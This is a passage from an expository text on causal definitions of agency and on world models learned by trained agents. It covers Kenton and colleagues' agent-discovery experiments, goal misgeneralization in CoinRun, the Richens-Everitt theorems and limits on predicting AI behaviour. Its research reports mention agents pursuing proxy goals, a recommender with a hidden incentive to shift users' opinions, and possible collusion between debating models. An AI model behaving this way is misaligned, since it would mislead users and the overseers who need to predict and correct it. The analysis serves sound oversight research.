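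Kenton and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that something is an agent if attributing goals to it helps explain what it does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised this idea in 2018 by testing whether a goal allows a shorter description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test could count the rock as an agent. The test also fails for a system that makes a single two-way choice, since no goal can shorten a description as brief as "goes right".

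### The mouse and the cheese

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not.

If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. An experimenter can change the cheese, the ice or both.

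| Mouse ends up where it intended | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When the cheese moves to the left, the best rule reverses. It also reverses when the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it heads for, because heading away from the cheese then works best. A mouse that switches direction in these cases is an agent under the definition.

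The mouse has to know about the change, and it can learn only from experience, so the experimenter makes the change permanent and lets the mouse learn over many trials. If she moved the cheese on a single trial after the mouse had formed its habit, the mouse would go right as usual, and she would learn nothing about whether it can adapt. The test therefore needs what Hammond and colleagues call pre-policy interventions, which are made before the policy is selected.

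### Telling ends from means

The mouse's model has three ordinary variables: its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which stands for the function that produces it. In the same order, these are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues find the arrows among the six variables by testing them in pairs. They vary one variable in the pair, hold the four outside it fixed and check whether the second responds. There are 30 ordered pairs, and testing a pair can take several experiments because a response may appear only for some settings of the other variables.

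The reversals in the table reveal two arrows between mechanisms, one from the ice and one from the cheese, both to the decision rule. Causal models usually have no such arrows. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature is the same whatever happens to the rest of the model.

The mouse's rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, so these arrows do not yet show what the mouse wants. The experimenter can find out by cutting a variable's effects. Suppose she cuts the effect of the mouse's position by giving the mouse cheese on half of all trials, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the ice changes, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, and the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is.

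Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it passes two checks:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The second check ensures that V adapts because of its consequences. If a coin toss determined its position, the mouse would have no reason to follow the cheese, because its choice would have no effect.

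One algorithm runs these experiments and marks the terminal arrows. A second algorithm turns the result into a causal influence diagram, labelling a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's model has one terminal arrow, from the distribution of the cheese to the decision rule, so the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance node.

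### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions.

1. Every agent has a decision that can affect its own utility, and decisions and utilities connected in this way all belong to one agent.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, which requires that they are aware of it.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
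4. Only decisions adapt because of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Optimal response is the most demanding of these. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the best direction changes from right to left, but their success rates differ by only one percentage point. A real mouse would need many thousands of trials to notice the difference. Real animals and trained networks also change their behaviour for no reason. Outside a simulator, nobody can intervene on every variable.

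Detecting a decision requires weaker conditions than recovering the whole diagram. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path from the decision to that utility, and this variable must matter enough to affect what the agent does. There must also be some change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, the algorithm finds the decision but may also label other variables as decisions. Adaptation is therefore fairly good evidence of agency, but a system may fail to adapt only because it did not notice the change.

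Kenton and colleagues worry most about their assumption on how decisions and utilities connect. In one of their examples, a robot helps a human and shares her utility, but has to infer what she wants from her choices. Terminal arrows connect both of them to the same utility, so the algorithm treats them as one agent. In another example, an agent's decision affects only another agent's utility, and the first agent can benefit only by adopting a rule that the other agent will respond to. The algorithm fails to identify the first agent's choice as a decision.

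### Two diagrams that hid an incentive

The arrows between mechanisms can reveal problems that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. For example, the redesigned post recommender can regain its incentive to influence opinions if its click predictor learns from past users. In Kenton and colleagues' graph, an arrow then runs from the way posts affect opinions to the predictor, and another runs from the predictor to the recommender's policy. The recommender is adapting to how people can be influenced, which is the sign of goal-directed influence in this framework. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test can be trusted only if decision rules are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

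Their other case is the actor-critic system, where a critic scores the actor's choices. In 2019 Paul Christiano questioned the method with a plausible diagram in which only the critic is an agent and its utility is accuracy. The path test applied to this diagram misses the system's pursuit of reward. The experiments would show that the actor is an agent too, because its rule responds to the critic's scores. The system has two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent path test does not apply. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram with a single agent that pursues reward, but they did not prove that this simplification was valid.

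### When several agents act as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which the group makes a single rational decision, correctly predicts what the group does. The predictions must also hold under interventions, so changing the detailed model and then simplifying it must give the same result as simplifying it first and then making the corresponding change.

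The actor-critic system meets this condition. An accurate critic gives each action a score equal to its expected reward, and the actor picks the action with the highest score. The pair therefore picks the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of how actions lead to states and states to rewards. So one can leave the critic out and model a single agent that maximises reward, and the path test then finds the missing incentive.

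A shared goal is not enough to make two agents act as one. Suppose each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there, whereas a single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two would behave as one agent if each chose assuming that the other would respond in the best way. So when Kenton and colleagues' algorithm treats the robot and the human it helps as one agent, it may predict better coordination than the two achieve.

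Jørgensen and colleagues also measured degrees of collective agency in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country may pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the preferences of the country as a whole. They then predicted pollution as if each country were a single agent, and compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicts the pollution that would occur without any change in preferences.

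| How the country decides | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Best total result for its citizens, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The low error in the first row was to be expected, because the citizens' utilities add up to a utility of the form the model assumes for a country. The median vote result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that it would fit. The poor result for the random citizen is partly due to chance, because no model can predict who will be drawn.

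If prediction is the only criterion, anything can count as an agent, because whatever it does is optimal for a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between circumstances. They prove that, under some technical conditions, components with fixed rules cannot combine into a non-trivial agent. They suggest that such results could help rule out collusion when language models debate before a human judge, but they have not applied the method to language models.

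### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

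The same goes for most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train a network on the mouse's problem with the cheese mostly on the right, and then freeze its weights. The network goes right and succeeds 70% of the time. If the cheese is then mostly on the left, the network still goes right and succeeds only 30% of the time. If the developers retrain it, it learns to go left and again succeeds 70% of the time, so the agent is the training process, including the policy it produces.

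Kenton and colleagues think that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that created it, and that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process. This affects how to read the incentives in earlier sections. A click-maximising recommender shows only panda posts because training favoured policies that changed people's opinions. Once its weights were frozen, it would keep showing panda posts even if they stopped changing anyone's opinions.

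What counts as a decision also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it instead leaves out whether the reading is correct, the blueprint is still a decision, but its utility is the thermometer. All three models describe the same designer from different points of view.

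### Finding an agent in records

When nobody can run the experiments, agents may still be detectable in records of what happened, which is where Compagno and Zennaro (2026) look for them in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, and neither affects the other. In the records, the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold, and the room is always warm. The causal graph cannot explain this correlation between the weather and the heater.

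An ordinary counterfactual takes what happened and adds an imagined intervention. Compagno and Zennaro instead treat what happened as the result of an agent's intervention and imagine the system without it. Their model contains two copies of the system with the same exogenous values. Take a room with a heater on a cold day. In the untouched copy, the room is cold. In the observed copy, the agent sets the heater according to the untouched copy's temperature, so it turns the heater on and the room becomes warm. The heater setting therefore depends on a temperature that never occurred. Using two copies avoids a circle in which temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the same temperature.

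They propose treating a dependence that the graph rules out as a sign that an agent has intervened. This works only if the graph is correct and no hidden common cause connects the weather with the heater. Finding no such dependence doesn't show that there is no agent. A working thermostat would also produce the same records as a person who turns on the heater when she feels cold. The method therefore detects control but, unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, cannot show whether the controller would adapt if the heater started to cool the room.

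Compagno and Zennaro return to experiments to find out what an agent is aiming at. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs. If people stop smoking when something blocks the pleasure, but carry on when something prevents the tar, they smoke for the pleasure. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means in a similar way. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the causal graph and acts before outside conditions change, but not that it acts optimally. They have tried the method only on simulated data from these two small examples.

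### Which variables are mechanisms?

Kenton and colleagues' test starts from a model that already separates ordinary variables from mechanisms, but a physical system does not come with its variables sorted. Applying the test requires knowing what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of the policy's effects. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised this problem in a comment on Zachary Kenton's 2022 forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a wish to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

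Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that it arises naturally when a situation repeats. The paper's example is an algorithm that plays a slot machine repeatedly. Its rule in the second round depends on what it won in the first, and those winnings depend on the machine's payout rates. If one leaves the first round's play and winnings out of the model, an arrow runs directly from the payout rates to the later rule. One then treats the payout rates in both rounds as a single variable, and the rules in both rounds as another. These variables are mechanisms because they persist across rounds, while anything that changes from round to round is an ordinary variable.

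Everitt attributed the spinal reflex to a decision by evolution, which would have given people another reflex in other surroundings, much as a thermostat's behaviour comes from a decision by its designers. He contrasted such systems with "proper agents", his term for agents in their own right. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his ideas on this as half-developed.

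The reply works well for repeated situations, but it leaves open how much of a system's history to include. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, then the rock and the plumber's choice together would be an agent too. A longer version of the discussion adds the objection that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event, so their policy does not stay fixed from round to round while everything else varies. One author answered that the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise even if nobody does.

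### A frozen model that can read

Where to draw the line is a practical question for language models. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so by the reasoning above it should not be an agent apart from its training. Yet if someone describes the mouse's problem in the prompt and adds that the cheese is now mostly on the left, a capable model will go left without retraining. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people adapt when someone tells them of a change, and note that natural language makes this easy.

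Whether the frozen model passes the test depends on how the diagram represents the prompt. Suppose the model was trained on many versions of the mouse's problem, each with a prompt that gives the probability of cheese on the right. It goes right if the probability is above 0.5 and left if it is below. If the prompt is an ordinary variable with an information link to the decision, the decision rule includes both of these responses. Moving the cheese does not change that rule, so the model has not adapted. If the prompt is only the experimenter's way of giving the model information about the change, the rule changes from "go right" to "go left", so the model has adapted.

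Suppose the notes become false and give 0.9 whenever the true probability is 0.1. The frozen network still follows them and succeeds 30% of the time. Only further training would teach it to do the opposite of what they advise. A language model that saw its repeated failures in its context might work this out without training, as a person would. Asking which changes a frozen model adapts to therefore makes more sense than asking whether it is an agent. The model can adapt to a change if its context reveals the change and it has learned to use that information. For any other change, the agent still includes the training process.

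In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report experiments that come close to this test, although they did not set out to apply it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model did equally well when they reflected or rotated the maze, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was responding to where the goal was rather than favouring a particular direction.

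Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some mazes, as a rough check of whether the model pursued the key only as a means to the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door the key was useless, and a system that pursued it only as a means would ignore it. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the goal in its prompt did not always override this association.

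A system may also fail to adapt because it misperceives its situation. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the errors may come from an inaccurate internal map. The evidence that the model used this map is weaker, because editing the model's activity at a single layer did not change its moves, while editing it across all layers did.

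Such failures raise the question of how to measure goal-directedness when a system is neither a perfect optimiser nor a rock. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate it from ability. They define it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, however limited. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and can measure the blocks as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

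"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. Every model measured a block more often when finding its height was the whole task than when it was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score captures a stable trait. The models tested were available in early 2025 and have all since been superseded, so the method matters more now than the scores.

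Results like these show that real systems violate the assumption of optimal response to varying degrees. If a model measures only once, it may miss a change it could have detected, and an experimenter applying Kenton and colleagues' test would then miss an arrow.

All such measures compare behaviour with a goal that the researchers have chosen. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that these measures fail when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal in the prompt, though training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring after one attempt gets the same score whether it is neglecting the tower or pursuing one of those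 other goals.

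## A trained agent under changed conditions: what its behaviour reveals of its causal model

The tests in the earlier sections, such as the one for an instrumental control incentive, describe policies that are optimal for a stated utility in a known graph. Training, however, produces a policy that did well in the situations it met. When conditions change, that policy may fail because nobody has retrained it. It may also turn out to have a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

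The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but missed the coin. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

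Judged by score alone, this failure can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it also helps to pick training levels adversarially, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In such levels, the coin and the end of the level tend to be in different places.

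In causal terms, the coin's position and the end of the level are variables that coincided throughout training, and moving the coin is an intervention that separates them. An agent that handles many such interventions well must have learned something about how its environment works.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best policy's. Each change is an intervention that fixes a variable or transforms its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose well without further training.

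The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the delivery robot again chooses between two routes. Route A is worth 10 if it is dry and 0 if it is flooded, and route B is worth 7 either way. An experimenter wants to find out how often a blocked drain floods route A, using only the robot's choices.

She announces a lottery. With probability q, workers will block the drain, and otherwise they will make sure the road is dry. The robot knows q but has to choose before it learns which happened. If a blocked drain floods the road with probability p, route A is worth 10 − 10pq. The robot should therefore switch from A to B when pq reaches 0.3. If it switches at q = 0.5, then p = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

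Next, the workers clear the drain instead of blocking it. The robot now prefers A, so the other outcome of the lottery has to make B better, which the workers do by flooding the road. If a clear drain leads to a flood with probability r, route A is worth 10q(1 − r), and the robot switches when q(1 − r) is 0.7. A switch at q = 0.8 gives r = 0.125. Floods are more likely with a blocked drain than with a clear one, so the drain affects the road.

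Finally, the workers leave the drain alone in the first half of the lottery. If the robot now switches at about 0.897, the road normally floods 22% of the time. The drain must therefore be blocked on 20% of days (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.22), which gives the experimenter the whole causal model.

In general, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in expected utility between the two decisions under the first and second interventions. The switching point is

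q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₂).

The second intervention fixes every variable that affects utility, so Δ₂ can be calculated from the utility function, and the switching point then gives Δ₁. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect utility directly and work back to their causes one at a time.

If an agent has some regret, its causal model can be recovered only approximately from its behaviour. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.6, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 in the first lottery, and the experimenter will infer a value of p between 0.75 and 0.5. While regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose with low regret.

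### What the theorem assumes

The decision may affect utility only directly, not through any other variable. The robot's choice of route does not flood the road, so that example qualifies. The post recommender does not qualify, because its posts affect clicks partly through the user's opinions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction with a method that queries optimal policies.

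The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, and the model must include all common causes of its variables. The theorem holds for almost all environments. An exception is an environment where some variable changes the spread of utility but not its average, because the agent then has no reason to respond to that variable.

The experimenter also has to know the agent's utility function, and CoinRun shows how easily she could be wrong about it. Suppose the robot actually values route B at 5. In the first lottery it switches when pq is 0.5, which is at q = 0.83. An experimenter who thinks it values B at 7 will calculate p as 0.3 / 0.83 = 0.36 instead of 0.6. She could discover her mistake by having the workers flood the road with a known probability and otherwise keep it dry. A robot that values B at 7 would switch when that probability is 0.3, and one that values it at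 5 would switch when it is 0.5. But this takes another experiment, just as researchers had to move the coin to discover the CoinRun agent's goal.

A forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, objects to the assumption that agents are told which intervention has occurred. Real agents have to find out through their senses, which are part of the same world. One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment that the assumption is unnatural, but replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one. An agent that can cope without an announcement could ignore the announcement if given one, so the theorem covers that agent too.

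The post's other objection is to the term "world model", which suggests a component that the agent consults when it plans. The theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices. The reconstruction uses variables the experimenter picked, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to them. This makes the theorem less useful to designers who want to build on an agent's planning process, as Holtman does with planning worlds.

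Richens and Everitt suggest that designers could extract causal models from capable agents and use them in methods that need a causal model, including those for measuring harm. However, the extracted model gives only the results of interventions, which do not determine counterfactuals, as the two storm models show. An agent can therefore have no regret under any change and still lack the information to tell whether a treatment killed someone who would have lived without it.

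The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom, and a hospital then starts giving everyone a drug that suppresses the symptom. If the disease causes the symptom, the absence of the symptom no longer suggests that a patient is healthy, but if the symptom causes the disease, the drug prevents the disease. Records of which patients had the symptom and which had the disease fit both possibilities, so no training method can guarantee a good diagnosis after the change without further data or assumptions that establish which causes the other.

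### Agents that pursue many goals

Developers increasingly want one agent that can carry out many different instructions in the same environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for such agents. Each instruction sets a goal, which is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other.

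Suppose a robot on an icy floor ends up on the side it heads for with probability 0.75. It can meet its goal either by beeping, then heading right 100 times and ending up on the right at most k times, or by flashing a light, then heading right 100 times and ending up on the right more than k times. The robot cannot improve its chances after its first action, so a capable robot starts with the signal for the likelier result. It flashes when k is 60 and beeps when k is 90. It switches at about k = 75, so an observer can infer the probability of 0.75 from its choices.

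The theorem allows for imperfect agents. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and suppose the agent's probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the example, n is 201, because each of the 100 attempts involves two subgoals and the signal adds one more. The error is at most 0.043 for a perfect agent and at most 0.061 for an agent with δ = 0.5, which may succeed only half as often as it could. Long goals therefore reveal a lot even about a fairly unreliable agent. But nothing can be recovered from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, and such an agent need not have learned a world model.

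The model recovered here contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, but not how the parts of that state affect one another. For example, if two variables always change together, the agent can plan without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know only if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

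### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents do very well at some tasks and fail completely at others. If an agent fails completely at even one goal in the set, δ is 1 and the bound places no limit on the error. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose their actions deterministically, based only on the goal and the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, at which its success rate falls below the required level.

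This rules out an imperfect agent of this kind that meets the same standard for goals of every length, but not one that meets it up to some length, which is all the bound requires. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals for each probability it recovers, so failures on other goals do not matter.

Lu and colleagues build on this by testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Logging in, for example, may be the one step on which a long web task depends, and an agent can have that step right while being wrong about much else. If the agent meets the standard on goals that isolate a single transition, the error for that transition is at most

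1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.75, this bound is 0.030, compared with 0.065 for the earlier one. But the algorithm needs the true probability as an input to issue a certificate, so it can only certify an agent's knowledge of steps that people already understand.

Experiments also suggest that the method tolerates failures. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. Yet the average error in the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the goals got longer at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its condition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a related result for agents that do well only on average over a set of tasks, and only with high probability. The model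 that can be recovered from such agents is partial and covers those tasks.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and it may see only part of its environment. A stricter analysis also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master, although that number still grows exponentially with the length of the goals.

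The objection is right about the theorem's strictest form, but it has less force against the weaker claim that doing particular long tasks competently requires knowing the steps they depend on. The experiments that support this weaker claim used a very small environment. An agent that knows its environment but plans badly would fail the test, so failing is not evidence that an agent lacks this knowledge.

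### Predicting an agent from its record

Both theorems use an agent's choices across a wide range of changes or goals. Developers about to release a system usually have a record of how it behaved in the conditions they tested, and want to know what it will do in other conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much developers can predict from such a record.

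They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the tested environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI will then treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one of its two levels, here called the good level. The table gives the share of all patients who are healthy, first in the record and then according to two causal models that both fit the record exactly.

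| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Record: good blood pressure and healthy | 20% | 40% |
| Record: poor blood pressure and healthy | 20% | 20% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. Nobody can tell from the record which model the AI has.

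The record does narrow the range. In the tested population, 40% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the second drug changes nothing for them. Among these patients, treatment 1 is ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The record contains nothing about how the other 60% would do with good blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, all of them would be healthy on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1, and in the best case the reverse. So the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 must lie between

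0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, meaning that for each limit, some model that fits the record reaches it. The range includes 0, so an observer cannot rule out either treatment. She could rule one out if the new conditions were more common in the record. Suppose that, as here, everyone with good blood pressure was healthy on treatment 1 and half were healthy on treatment 0, but that these patients made up more than two thirds of the total. The whole range would then be above 0, and she could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

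That calculation takes the AI's goal as given and varies only its beliefs. But the AI may have learned its own idea of health, as the CoinRun agent learned its own idea of success. If a patient who is healthy by the recorded measure has at least a 0.9 probability of being healthy by the AI's measure, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1, and the record is useless for this purpose.

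Errors in the AI's beliefs about the tested environment widen the range too. Records from several environments and justified assumptions about hidden causes narrow it. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, no record, however large, can rule out any decision.

These limits are compatible with the theorem about robust agents because the two results start from different data. The flood experiment worked because the experimenter saw the robot choose under many lotteries. To recover an agent's causal model this way, she needs to observe its choices under the kinds of change she wants to predict. The theorem is therefore less useful for forecasting behaviour in untested conditions than its title might suggest.

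Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can learn from a record about whether an AI thinks its decisions are fair or harmful in the counterfactual sense. The observer can learn almost nothing about fairness, because whatever the record shows, the AI could believe that a patient's group would have made no difference to the patient's outcome. The observer can therefore never conclude that the AI means to be unfair. An observer can put limits on the harm that the AI believes it causes, but generally cannot determine it exactly.

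### Tests on large models

Experiments can partly answer whether large models have causal knowledge that survives a change of conditions. *From Word to World* (2025) reports tests in which language models predicted the next state of a text-based environment over many turns. The results are strong evidence that language models can serve as world models. But how well the predictions held up depended on how much of the relevant behaviour the data covered, how closely it matched the new situation, and how complex the environment was.

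Other researchers ask models causal questions directly. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes models' mistakes on counterfactual questions to two separate demands. A model must notice that the question changes a premise, and then work out what follows from the change. An error alone does not show which step went wrong.

A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret because, as *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) points out, a model may treat a correlation as a cause and still answer correctly. Training that rewards only the answer then strengthens the faulty reasoning, which goes unnoticed until conditions change. The CoinRun problem is similar, but involves a mistaken goal rather than a mistaken belief. The paper proposes also criticising the model's written reasoning, for example when it leaves out a possible common cause.

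*Caliper* (2026) uses three public sets of questions to examine whether publicly released models respond to the causal structure of a question or to cues in its wording. It mainly concludes that the usual test, which gives a model the question without examples or further training, is a flawed measurement, and that the results do not set an upper limit on what the models can do. Older scores are even less informative about current systems. Researchers still cite a figure of 64% on causal questions, which GPT-4 scored in 2023.

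Another experiment bears on whether developers need to build causal structure into a model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned simulators, which are not language models, with and without a causal graph in seven altered environments. When the simulators could observe everything, the version without a graph predicted the altered environments as well as the version with one. The graph helped when part of the environment was hidden and when its layout changed. This result is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns what an agent has to learn and leaves open whether developers have to build it in.

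None of these studies measures a model's regret across a broad set of interventions, so they don't show whether large models meet the theorem's condition. The forum post on Richens and Everitt's paper suggests a more direct experiment. Someone could describe interventions to a language model in words, such as a change in a person's diet, and use the proof's algorithm to work out which causal beliefs about health its decisions imply. The flood lottery would be easy to test this way, but the answers would reveal the model's beliefs about drains only if it was trying to maximise the value of the trip described in the prompt.

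## Language model agents: what they would have done and what they intended

Suppose a language model agent answers complaints for a shop. A customer writes politely that her lamp arrived broken, and the agent offers a refund. Would it have offered one if she had been rude? This question is about one particular run, so answering it means holding that run's exogenous values fixed. Sending the agent many rude complaints would show only how often rude customers get refunds.

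Language models are unusually well suited to counterfactual questions because people wrote most of the mechanism that generates their text. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The network's calculation is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the sampler. Two 2024 papers independently express this process as a structural causal model: *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues).

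### Replaying the noise

Both teams describe the sampler with a construction called Gumbel-max. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest log p(t) + noise(t).

The noise for each token is −log(−log V), where V is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the network gave it.

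Suppose the shop's agent can write only "refund" or "replace", each a single token. After the polite complaint, "refund" has probability 0.6 and "replace" has 0.4. After a rude one, these would be 0.45 and 0.55. In this run, the noise was 0.20 for "refund" and 0.50 for "replace".

| Complaint | Total for "refund" | Total for "replace" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | refund |
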